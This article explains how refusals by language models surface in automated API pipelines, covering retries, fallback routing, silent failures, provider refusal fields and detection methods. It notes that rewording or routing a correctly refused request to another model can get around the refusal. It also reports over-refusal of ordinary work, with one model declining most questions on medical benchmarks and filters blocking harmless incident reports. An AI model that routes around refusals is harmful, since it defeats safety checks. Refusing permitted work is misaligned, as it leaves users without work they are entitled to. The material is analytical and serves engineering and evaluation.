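# Model refusals inside automated pipelines: retries, fallback routing and silent failure

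## What happens when a program, not a person, receives a refusal?

A refusal occurs when a large language model (such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) or a safety system working alongside it declines all or part of a request because of policy or possible harm. A crash or an overloaded server is not a refusal, even though it also leaves the sender without an answer.

Most people encounter refusals in a chat window. Someone types a request, the model replies "I can't help with that", and the person knows they did not get what they wanted. They might then explain why they are asking, ask for something narrower, or give up.

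Programs also send requests to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another over a network. A developer writes a program that puts together a request containing the name of a model, some instructions and the text to work on. The program sends this to the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider's computers run the model and send back a response, a small block of structured data that holds the text the model wrote and a few fields meant for the program, such as how much text the model processed and why it stopped writing. The program takes out the part it needs and moves on to its next step.

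An automated caller is a program that sends requests to a model and acts on the replies without a person reading each one. It is often part of a pipeline, a series of automated steps in which the output of one step is the input of the next. Suppose the program saves each reply in a spreadsheet. If the model replies "I can't help with that", the program saves that sentence. This causes no error, because the refusal is text and arrives where the answer normally would.

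### A nightly job with 10,000 reports

A large company might use a model to sort its staff's incident reports, which cover injuries, chemical leaks, threats and break-ins to computer systems. Every night a script sends the model 10,000 reports, one at a time, and tells it to answer in one word: low, medium, high or critical. The script writes that word next to the report in a database. Early in the morning a second program alerts the staff on duty to the critical reports and puts the others in queues. One night the model labels 9,700 reports and refuses 300, perhaps because they quote a threatening letter, name the chemicals that leaked or contain malicious code found on a laptop.

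The numbers are invented, but the type of work is ordinary. Anthropic (2026) studied a sample of its Claude API traffic for *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index reports. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of that traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. A narrower use, sorting emails into predefined labels, is almost the same job as labelling incident reports and made up 0.23% of the traffic.

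### How much API use is automated?

The Economic Index is probably the closest public measure of this, though it doesn't measure quite the right thing. Anthropic has Claude read a sample of transcripts and assign each one to a pattern of use. Two patterns count as automation. In the "directive" pattern, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed. The other patterns count as augmentation, where the user learns something, works on a task with Claude, or asks for comments on their own work.

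In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported that 77% of business API use was automated, against about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat site. The January 2026 edition used one million API transcripts and one million Claude.ai conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. About three-quarters of the API transcripts counted as automation, compared with 45% of the Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic classed 64% of the API transcripts as directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

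*Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), reported that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made up a large part of the sampled API traffic. It splits coding work into many small API calls, each of which gets its own label, and this may explain some of the drop. The same edition still describes API workflows as far more likely to be directive than other use. The newest edition, from June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), keeps the same definition of automation, but its main text applies it to people's own sessions in Claude's apps and not to the API. The "three-quarters" figure is from November 2025, and the share on this measure is probably lower today.

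None of these numbers measures the share of replies that nobody reads. Someone who asks Claude.ai to "translate this document" and then reads the translation counts as automation, while a program that sends a draft back to the model five times for improvement, with no person watching, could count as augmentation. Each API record also contains only one prompt and response, so the classification can't account for the rest of the exchange. The data cover only traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, which excludes every other company's models.

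*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours worked by employees with those worked by AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing and by monitoring the pipelines. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, and other companies are likely to be well behind it. Still, if people there cannot read all the output, whether anyone finds out about a refusal depends a lot on what the monitoring tools look for.

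### Three kinds of refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, describes three ways a refusal can reach a program. The details differ by provider.

A model-written refusal is ordinary text that the model produces because training has shaped it to decline certain requests. In the nightly job, the database would hold a sentence such as "I'm not able to assist with this content" where the word "high" should be. The refusal can also be partial. If the script had asked for a label and a short summary, the model might give the label but decline to summarise the threatening letter. These refusals have no fixed wording, so they are hard for a program to detect.

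A classifier refusal comes from a separate safety system, a model that sorts text into categories, in this case roughly "allowed" and "not allowed". The classifier reads the request or the reply and blocks it if it is not allowed, even though the model writing the reply might otherwise have answered normally. With Claude, this can happen during streaming, when the provider sends the text piece by piece as the model writes it. A program may therefore already have the first few words of an answer when the block comes. Unlike a model-written refusal, a classifier refusal carries a refusal signal, a field or code that lets a program detect the refusal without reading the text.

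In the third case, the provider rejects the request with an error before the model runs. Anthropic lists "API input and copyright validation" in this category. If the input fails these checks, the program gets back error code 400, the standard web code for a bad request, with no label or sentence. Not every 400 error is a refusal, because a badly formatted request can produce one too. Networks fail often, so most programs contain some code for handling errors. This makes the error less likely to go unnoticed, though a developer may mistake it for a bug.

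The 300 refusals in the example could be any mixture of these. Code that handles one kind may not handle the others. An error handler won't detect a polite refusal written in the severity column, and a search for phrases like "I can't help" will miss a reply that a classifier cut off after two words.

### What the program can do next

A careful developer may have the program set the report aside for a person. Otherwise, an automated caller can do four things.

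The program can retry by sending the same request to the same model again. Developers build retries into nearly all software that uses a network because many failures are temporary, such as when the server is busy or the program has sent too many requests in a minute. But the cause of a refusal is usually the request itself, which a retry doesn't change. Anthropic warns developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal. If the script retries each of the 300 reports three times, it sends 900 extra requests and probably gains little.

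The program can reword the request and send it to the same model again. The developer might add a line explaining that the texts are workplace incident reports and that the model only has to label them, which can help an innocent request through. The program might also cut the passage that seems to cause the trouble, but this can change the result. If it deletes the malicious code from a report about a break-in, the incident looks less serious than it was, and the model may label it "medium" when the full text deserved "critical". Misleading wording can also get a harmful request through. In a longer exchange, earlier messages matter too. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a classifier refusal, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

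The program can fall back, which means sending the refused or failed request to a different model, from the same provider or another one. In October 2025 Anthropic was advising developers who often ran into refusals with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 to try the older Sonnet 4, "which has different usage restrictions". Its current documentation recommends that developers set up an automatic fallback to another Claude model so that users do not see the refusal. A gateway, or router, can also handle the fallback for the developer. This is a service or software layer that sits between callers and several providers and chooses where each request goes. For the nightly job, a fallback might fill in all 300 missing labels, but the two models may draw the line between "medium" and "high" in different places, which would leave the database with labels on two slightly different scales.

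The program can also carry on as if the refusal were a normal answer, usually because the developer did not write a check for refusals. This is called a silent failure, meaning that the pipeline neither reports nor handles the refusal, so later steps treat the result as normal. In the example, the second program finds a sentence in the severity column that matches none of its four labels. The code that handles unmatched values, which somebody may have written without refusals in mind, might then put the report in the lowest queue.

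Programs often combine retries with fallback routing. A script might retry twice, then fall back to a second model and store whatever that model returns without checking it. A person in a chat window can read the refusal before deciding what to do, but the developer of an automated caller has to decide in advance, perhaps by months, for requests that nobody has seen yet.

### Correct refusals and false positives

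Some refusals are false positives, meaning that the model mistakenly refuses a request that the provider's own policy allows.

Most of the 300 refusals in the example are probably false positives. Giving a severity label to a report about a chemical leak does not help anyone make a weapon, and a provider would be unlikely to want to forbid it. The safety system or the model reacted to the words in the report rather than to the labeling task. Some of the refusals could be correct, though, because anyone with access to the reporting form can type anything into it. Someone might paste in a request for working ransomware to see what the model behind the form would do, and the script would send it along with the real reports.

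False positives and correct refusals call for different treatment. Rewording the request or falling back to another model after a false positive gets the company a label it was entitled to. After a correct refusal, the same steps amount to looking for a way around it, and the fallback model may comply. The program usually cannot tell which case it is dealing with. A model-written refusal often gives a vague reason or none. A classifier refusal from Claude does include a category and a short explanation, such as that the request could enable cyber harm, but this only identifies the type of harm the classifier flagged. A report that quotes malicious code and a request to write some could both come back with the same category.

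To tell whether a refusal was a false positive, someone has to read the report, know what the script was asking for and compare both with the provider's policy. An employee could do this the next morning for a sample of 30 refused reports to get a rough idea of how many were false positives. A second model could judge each refusal during the night, but it could also be wrong, and it might refuse to read the report.

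## How can a program tell that it has been refused?

A program has to detect refusals before a company can sort them into correct ones and false positives. How easily it can do so depends on how the provider reports them.

Every response from a web service starts with a status code. A 200 means the service handled the request, codes in the 400s mean there was a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the service itself failed. Programs usually check this code first, and monitoring tools count the 400s and 500s as failures. A provider can report a refusal as an error, which existing code will probably catch, or return a 200 and put the refusal in a field inside the response, where only code written to check that field will find it.

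### Anthropic

Anthropic uses a 200 for classifier refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page covering its recent models from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, explains the format. A field called `stop_reason` normally records why the model stopped writing, for example because it had finished. After a refusal it holds the value `refusal`. A second field, `stop_details`, gives a short explanation and one of five categories:

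- `cyber`: the request could enable cyber harm, such as writing malware.
- `bio`: the request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods.
- `frontier_llm`: the request could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- `reasoning_extraction`: the request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.
- `general_harms`: the request falls under some other part of Anthropic's usage policy.

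The safe way for a program to detect a refusal is to check whether `stop_reason` equals `refusal`. A program that looks only for the five named categories will miss some refusals, because the category and explanation are both null when a refusal fits none of them. Anthropic calls null a normal, permanent value. The wording of the explanation can also change, so a program shouldn't search it for set phrases.

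Developers could easily trigger `reasoning_extraction` by accident, because they often ask a model to reason in writing before it answers. The developer of the nightly job, for example, might ask for two fields, "reasoning" and "severity". Anthropic lists a reasoning field in structured output among the common causes of this refusal. The job sends the same instruction with all 10,000 reports, so the instruction could cause refusals that have nothing to do with chemicals or threats. Asking for a short explanation of the label is fine.

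In batch processing, where a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later, Anthropic marks a refused item as `succeeded`. If a nightly job of 10,000 requests has 300 classifier refusals, a script that counts only successes and errors will report 10,000 successes. Anthropic tells developers to count refusals separately because monitoring based on error rates doesn't detect them.

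### OpenAI

OpenAI has several signals, and which one a program gets depends on what did the refusing.

OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes the model's answer follow a format, or schema, that the developer defines. A schema for a nightly job might have one field that accepts only four severity labels. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, a refusal doesn't necessarily fit the schema, so the response has a separate place for it. In the Chat Completions API, this is a field called `refusal`, next to the field for the answer. In the newer Responses API, it is a piece of content with the type `refusal`. Both contain the model's own words but no category for the refusal.

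OpenAI's safety system can also stop a reply partway through because it contains restricted content. Chat Completions then gives `content_filter` as the finish reason, while the Responses API marks the whole response as incomplete and gives the same reason. Both APIs use these fields to report that an answer hit its length limit too, so a program that doesn't check the reason might treat a filtered reply as one that was too long and request it again with a higher limit.

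Other refusals arrive as errors. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the code `cyber_policy`, which requests return when OpenAI has temporarily revoked a customer's access to the affected models. OpenAI may do this if the customer's traffic contains enough suspicious activity, so the error may have nothing to do with the request that received it. If someone pasted several requests for ransomware into the incident form, a later report about a slippery floor could come back with `cyber_policy`. Developers can send an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI restrict one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI may also return the code for a single suspicious request if it does not retain the customer's data.

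OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* lists a similar code, `bio_policy`, among 19 error codes that also include `server_error` and `image_too_large`. In July 2026 that list did not contain `cyber_policy`, so a developer who wrote an error handler from it would have missed that code.

OpenAI may also hold back a reply while it runs more checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a streamed reply starts late if it passes and never starts if it fails. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays in the API and in OpenAI's own apps. A program that waits a long time and gets no text could easily mistake this for a network fault.

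### Azure OpenAI

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and adds its own filters, which customers can configure. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* explains that the filters check the prompt and the reply against risk categories. If the content is too severe in any category, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category.

A user's post on Microsoft's site, *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, gives an example of a refusal returned as an HTTP error. The user had sent an ordinary purchasing request for an industrial safety instrument. The response had status 400, the error code `content_filter` and a more specific inner code, `ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation`. It also listed the filter's result for every category, all clear except one related to physical harm, which the filter had rated medium. The user suspected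 that the product's name had triggered the filter. The refusal was probably a false positive, but the 400 status made it easy to detect, and the category results made its cause fairly easy to diagnose.

| Signal | Where it sits | Success or error | Reason given | Partial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier refusal | `stop_reason` and `stop_details` | Success (200) | Category and explanation, or null for both | Possible in a stream; the program should discard it |
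| OpenAI, Structured Outputs refusal | `refusal` field or content part | Success | The model's own words, no category | The refusal replaces the answer |
| OpenAI, filtered reply | Finish reason or incomplete status | A response, but an incomplete one | Only `content_filter` | Possible |
| OpenAI, policy error | Error code such as `cyber_policy` | Error | The code names the policy area | Possible, since the error can arrive mid-stream |
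| Microsoft, Azure content filter | Error response | Error | Risk category | An error replaces the answer |
| Model-written refusal in ordinary text | Nowhere except the text | Success | Whatever the model writes | The model may do part of the task |

### Two refusals, step by step

Suppose a script sends a Claude model an incident report that quotes malicious code from a laptop, and the classifier blocks the request before the model writes anything. The response has HTTP status 200, an empty list where the answer should be, `refusal` as the stop reason and `cyber` as the category. Anthropic's sample of such a response lists 412 input tokens (the small units of text that models process) and no output tokens.

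If the script checks the stop reason first, it can set the report aside. If it instead tries to read the first item in the empty list, it will probably crash, but the developer will know that something is wrong. The worst version of the script joins whatever text it finds, gets an empty string, saves that in the severity column and moves on to the next report.

Suppose the developer also wants a summary and streams the reply, saving each piece as it arrives. The script has saved "An employee found a program on the laptop that" when the classifier blocks the rest. The stop reason comes only after that, at the end of the stream. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal. That is simple if the script holds the text in memory until the stream ends, but much harder if it has already passed the first words to another program.

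In OpenAI's streams, a `cyber_policy` error can arrive between pieces of an ordinary answer, so the script has to handle errors after the stream has started as well as before. When a model refuses a Structured Outputs request, the refusal text arrives as a separate type of event. A script that collects only answer text would miss it and end up with an empty answer.

### Refusals without a flag

None of this helps much when a model refuses in ordinary text, because the provider's software usually treats the refusal like any other finished answer.

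Soon after OpenAI introduced its `refusal` field, developers noticed that it could be null even when the model had refused. In *The refusal in the API is always null*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an exchange from August 2024 in which they asked GPT-4o mini how to build a bomb and it replied, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The `refusal` field was null and the finish reason was `stop`, which marks an answer that ended normally. Other forum members replied that the field only matters when a program asks for structured output. In a second thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a developer objected that OpenAI's description seemed to cover all calls, and that the field was useless if it stayed empty where people needed it.

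One participant in the second thread did get refusal text to appear in the refusal field, using a strict schema and a harmful question. The answer was empty, but the finish reason was still `stop`, so a program that checked only the finish reason would have missed the refusal.

In another, more worrying test from that thread, a participant sent a prompt that the model would not follow, with a schema that allowed only a number called `word_count`. The model returned zero and the `refusal` field was null, so a program could not distinguish the response from a real answer. In the nightly job, a schema that allows only "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" might have the same effect, with the model choosing "low" because it has no way to decline. These were a few informal tests on models from 2024, so they don't show how often this happens now.

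OpenAI's current guide describes a related problem. Because the model always tries to follow the schema, it may make things up when the input has nothing to do with the task. OpenAI suggests telling the model what to return in that case, such as empty values or a fixed sentence. A participant in the first thread added a field for policy violations to the schema. The developer of the nightly job could add a fifth label, "declined", though this only works if the model uses it.

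Providers could also train a model to flag its own refusals. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes putting a special marker at the start of every example refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to produce the marker before it declines. Software can then detect a refusal from the marker, without interpreting the text after it. It can also set a threshold on the marker's probability to control how readily the model refuses. Separate markers can stand for different types of refusal. But customers calling another company's API usually can't train the model this way.

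### Searching for familiar phrases

The nightly job in its original form doesn't need any of this. The output should be one of four words, so the script can set aside anything else. The developer can't tell from this check whether the model refused or just rambled, but it keeps stray sentences out of the queues. Summaries are harder to check because a refusal and a summary are both free text.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to detect refusals in text: searching for keywords, using a small classifier trained for the job, and asking a general-purpose model to judge.

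Keyword matching takes the least computation. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious retraining, uses a very simple version that converts the reply to lowercase and counts it as a refusal if it contains "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to". That may be good enough for replies to a set of harmful test questions, but in the nightly job it would flag an accurate summary saying that staff cannot enter the building because of a leak.

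A longer list can make this worse. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses about 50 strings, including "illegal", "OpenAI", "creativity" and "awesome coffee". Some of these presumably suited the replies the researchers were working with. A company that copied the list would flag any summary describing an illegal entry to a building.

Keyword lists also miss refusals, and they may miss more as models change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were also repetitive. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to explain their refusals, so there are fewer fixed phrases to search for.

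Two recent studies compared ways of detecting refusals. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested models on requests to design toxic proteins. Keyword matching was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, was right 94.0% of the time. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap. String matching agreed with human readers on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a model trained partly to recognise refusals, agreed on 96.3%. This study used older, smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. If those models use more stock phrases, that could explain why string matching did better, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

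*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses keyword matching to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, on the grounds that earlier work had checked it against human labels and that it is easier to reproduce than a judgment from a company's private model. The paper also compares it with LlamaGuard-3, which usually found fewer refusals, probably because it was built to recognise harmful content rather than refusals. The exception was a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, where keyword matching found refusals in 0.4% of cases and LlamaGuard-3 in 3.2%. Such a model doesn't reliably use the standard refusal phrases that keyword matching looks for.

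Even a good detector can produce many false alarms when refusals are rare. Suppose the nightly job asks for 10,000 summaries, the model refuses 300, and a detector is wrong 3.7% of the time on both refusals and real summaries. It would catch about 289 of the refusals but also flag about 359 of the 9,700 real summaries, so more than half of its alerts would be false. This calculation is rough because the two error rates would rarely be equal in practice. A person could still check 648 flagged replies much faster than 10,000, but a program that retried every flagged request would redo hundreds of good summaries.

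### Asking a second model

A second model can detect refusals using context that a keyword search ignores. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to edit people's posts, and some returned a refusal instead of an edit. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to identify the refusals and found that it worked better than keywords. They told this judge model that an edited post is not a refusal just because it moralises or argues against engaging with another post. They asked the judge twice about each reply and counted it as a refusal if either answer was yes. This should catch more refusals but also produce more false alarms.

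A small trained classifier costs less to run than a large judge model. *Measuring What Matters* cautions that the free classifiers are trained on generic examples and may need further training on a particular application's refusals.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. Suppose a model won't summarise a threatening letter but offers advice on workplace safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) prints a judge prompt from AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. That prompt counts a reply as a refusal if it redirects the question and suggests more positive or legal alternatives. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses a judge that answers "no", meaning the reply is not a refusal, when a reply declines the main request but still provides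 alternatives or general advice on the topic. The researchers replaced an earlier judge prompt because it flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information.

The second rule suits a study of how well other judges spot harmful output, because it keeps replies that still contain something to assess. But if a pipeline's next step expects a summary, advice on workplace safety is no use, and the developer would want the AgentHarm rule. The AgentHarm prompt also excludes replies that blame a technical problem or missing information from a tool, which helps the program distinguish refusals from faults. However, the scorer marks an agent's whole run as refused if the judge answers yes for any message, so a company using it on long jobs would need to check whether the agent declined one step or stopped altogether.

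### Is there a common standard?

OpenTelemetry probably comes closest. This open project defines shared names for monitoring data so that one monitoring tool can read records from many systems, and it has a set of conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers records of individual calls to a model, still had the status "Development" in April 2026, so the names may change.

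OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for why a model stopped, but no separate field for refusals. *Gen AI*, the project's list of field names, describes the stop reasons as a list of text values and gives `stop` and `length` as examples. The project's Python code names five standard values: `content_filter`, `error`, `length`, `stop` and `tool_calls`. Other values are allowed, so a tool can keep Anthropic's `refusal` or translate it to `content_filter`, the nearest standard value. *FinishReasonType*, from the software toolkit Koog, shows one way to keep the original value. It has four standard reasons and a custom type that preserves a provider's own wording.

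If the tool keeps `refusal`, a chart that counts only `content_filter` will leave out Claude's refusals. If it translates the value to `content_filter`, the chart will include them, but it will mix requests that Anthropic declined before any output with OpenAI replies that a filter cut short. There is no standard field for Anthropic's category and explanation, so the tool has to add one or discard that information.

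A flagged refusal can also be lost when software converts different providers' responses to a common format. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a development plan for website software, would copy OpenAI's `finish_reason` and Anthropic's `stop_reason` into the same field. But in the forum test where OpenAI's `refusal` field worked, the finish reason was `stop`, so the software would record that refusal as a normal answer unless it also copied the `refusal` field. An Azure refusal of the same request would come back as a 400 error, which a monitoring tool would probably count with badly formatted requests.

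OpenTelemetry also allows provider-specific formats. It lists separate names for Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini, Azure OpenAI and others, which show which provider's additional fields to expect. This preserves detail, but a company that uses four providers still needs code that handles all four formats.

Model-written refusals are the hardest to find afterwards. OpenTelemetry would record one as `stop`, like any other finished answer, and its Python code doesn't save the text of prompts and replies unless the developer turns that on. This default is sensible because the text may contain private information, as incident reports certainly would. But with it, the company couldn't later search its monitoring records for the wording of refusals it had missed.

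## What goes wrong when nobody notices a refusal?

After a silent failure, a company has little reason to suspect missed refusals, so it is unlikely to search its records for them. The nightly job finishes on time, the database holds some output for every report, and the error charts stay flat. Problems start later, when a person or another program relies on the results.

### How refusals get lost

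Monitoring that tracks only the error rate misses classifier refusals from Claude, whether or not the requests are batched, because these refusals arrive as successful responses. If a company switched to a newer model and refusals rose from 3% to 30%, the error rate wouldn't change.

Having a fallback can make a developer too confident. Anthropic warns that retry code may leave out the fallback setting, and that background jobs need the setting too. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the original refusal. The same code could therefore leave more reports unlabeled on a busy night than on a quiet one.

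A program that receives an empty reply often fills the gap with a default value. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that look up documents before answering, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 4,065 apparent refusals into safety refusals, replies that lacked information, and "other". Claude returned nothing about 4% of the time, and the researchers counted those blanks as "other". The paper doesn't explain the blanks, which may have had a technical cause. But when the researchers read through replies in the "other" category, most could have been classed as safety refusals, so the default probably misclassified many of the blanks. In the nightly job, a default of "low" would be worse, because nobody could tell it apart from a real label.

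A program can also store the refusal itself as data. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, models refused to edit some posts that contained hate speech. The researchers removed the refusal messages, which they would otherwise have analysed as opinions on a contested topic.

Sometimes the next step in the pipeline is another model, which may accept the refusal as an ordinary answer. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, passed 154 refusals to seven tools that look for bias in model output. Four were language models acting as judges. The Mistral judge flagged one refusal. The Llama judge flagged 17, and in 10 of those it identified the refusal itself as a possible harm. The two Gemma judges flagged most refusals, but also most ordinary answers. One of the simpler tools, a list of hateful words called HurtLex, flagged every refusal, because the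 list contains "can" and the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t".

An empty reply can also lead the next model to give a false explanation. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) looks at AI agents whose tools report success but return no data. An agent might admit that it found nothing, make up an answer, or blame a privacy rule or company policy that doesn't exist. A blocked request to Claude looks much the same to the next model, since it also reports success but returns no content. If the first step of a pipeline passes that empty reply to a second model, the second model might write a refusal of its own, and a developer who found it would probably look for the cause in the wrong step.

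### Refusals in a shop window

In the best-known case, people noticed in January 2024 that some products on Amazon had refusal messages for titles. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* described a three-drawer dresser whose title began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and quoted a product description that still contained the placeholders "[product]" and "[task 1]". Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024) reported a wave of similar listings that social media users had spotted.

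The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes a Washington Post article on a product with a slightly different title. In that title, the model apologised that it couldn't complete the task "without the initial input". This is a technical fault, not a refusal, because the seller had apparently sent the model an incomplete request. Both kinds of message ended up in the title field. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), Amazon removed the titles and said it was improving its review systems.

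The sellers may have used scripts or pasted the text by hand without reading it. Shoppers found the mistake because the titles were public and absurd. The public can't see a refusal in a company's incident database, and one that has been turned into the word "low" doesn't look like a mistake. Most of the newer evidence comes from researchers, who often have to account for every reply.

### Why the loss is biased

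Unnoticed refusals can bias the data because models and filters refuse texts for their content, and reports that mention weapons, chemicals or violence are often the serious ones. If the company instead lost 300 of its 10,000 reports at random, its percentages would stay almost the same.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports are severe, meaning they should be labeled "high" or "critical". The model correctly labels every report it answers, but 250 of the 300 it refuses are severe. It has refused a quarter of the severe reports and only one in 180 of the others.

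| What the company does with the 300 refused reports | Severe reports counted | Reports in total | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a person label them correctly | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Drops them | 750 | 9,700 | 7.7% |
| Counts them all as "not severe" | 750 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Counts them all as "severe" | 1,050 | 10,000 | 10.5% |

Dropping the refused reports is nearly as inaccurate as counting them as harmless, even though it avoids guessing. The overall refusal rate of 3% also doesn't show that a quarter of the severe reports are missing. If the provider tightened its filter in March, the share of severe incidents would appear to fall that month, and a manager might wrongly credit the new safety training.

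The last two rows of the table give bounds that hold however many of the refused reports are severe. If the other labels are correct, the true share of severe reports is between 7.5% and 10.5%. Publishing this range is an honest way for a company to report its uncertainty, although the range widens quickly as refusals increase.

Real data can lose its extremes in a similar way. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well models predict viewers' emotional reactions to pictures. GPT-4.1 blocked explicit sexual images. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including corpses, accident victims and mutilated animals. These are presumably among the pictures that people react to most strongly. The researchers rescored all the models on the remaining pictures, which made the comparison fairer but excluded the most extreme pictures.

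### When social scientists use models to label data

Social scientists often "code" interviews, which means tagging passages with their themes. The work is slow, so automating it is tempting. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, tried this with interviews of 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. They split the interviews into short passages and asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each one.

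The researchers report that the models' guardrails (built-in limits on what they will discuss) led to "substantial narrative erasure". This is a serious problem for a study of what violence does to people, because the blocked passages may be the ones in which the men describe it.

An ordinary quality check, such as reviewing the list of themes, might not reveal this loss. The best runs found a match for all 11 of the final themes that human coders had identified, because a theme only has to turn up somewhere in the interviews. But counts of how often each theme came up would be wrong. To protect the interviews, the researchers chose models they could run on university servers. These models were small, with one billion and eight billion parameters, so the loss may be smaller with larger models.

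*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. They were highest on HateXplain, the dataset with the most references to particular groups. The researchers think that the names of groups make models overestimate the harm, which is plausible but not certain, because the datasets differ in other ways too. If it is right, a website using these models to clean up abusive posts would fail most often on posts that name a group.

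Kashif and colleagues measured how counting refusals as answers changes a comparison of bias between groups. In their first dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 and 33. With refusals excluded, one word-list tool rated the answers about North Koreans in the first dataset 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because the tool scored almost every refusal as unbiased. This made the group that the model refused more often look better treated than it did when refusals were excluded. Counting refused incident reports as "not severe" is the same mistake. Only one of the three models in the study, a small one, refused any requests, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

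### A medical exam that the model declined to finish

The most detailed recent case is from July 2026. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks (standard question sets), four with text and four with medical images. They gave the same questions to two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and to OpenAI's GPT-5. They scored the answers against fixed answer keys and recorded refusals separately.

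Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on six of the eight benchmarks. The other models rarely refused, apart from Opus 4.8, which refused 7% of one set of radiology questions.

| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 | Accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3–96.0% |
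| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7–76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5–54.6% |
| MedXpertQA with images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | about 74% | 80.2% | 55.0–67.2% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | about 17% | 29.3% | 5.3–21.6% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | only 6 usable answers | 20.9–27.7% |

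The two "about" figures follow from the published counts. For RareBench, accuracy means that the correct disease came first in the model's list.

On MedQA and PubMedQA, the newest Claude model, Fable 5, comes last of the four models tested if refusals count as wrong answers and first if they don't. Someone who saw only the first set of scores would conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse at medicine. Okonkwo and colleagues argue that Fable 5 was less willing to answer but no less able, and their data mostly support this. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 didn't answer correctly, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models, so most of these questions weren't especially hard.

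The claim that Fable 5 beats the other models on the questions it answered is less secure, because the paper compares Fable 5's accuracy on those questions with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. A fairer test would use the same questions for every model. The published counts allow a rough version of that test for MedQA. Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered right, and GPT-5 must have got between 95% and 99% of those same questions right, so either model could be ahead.

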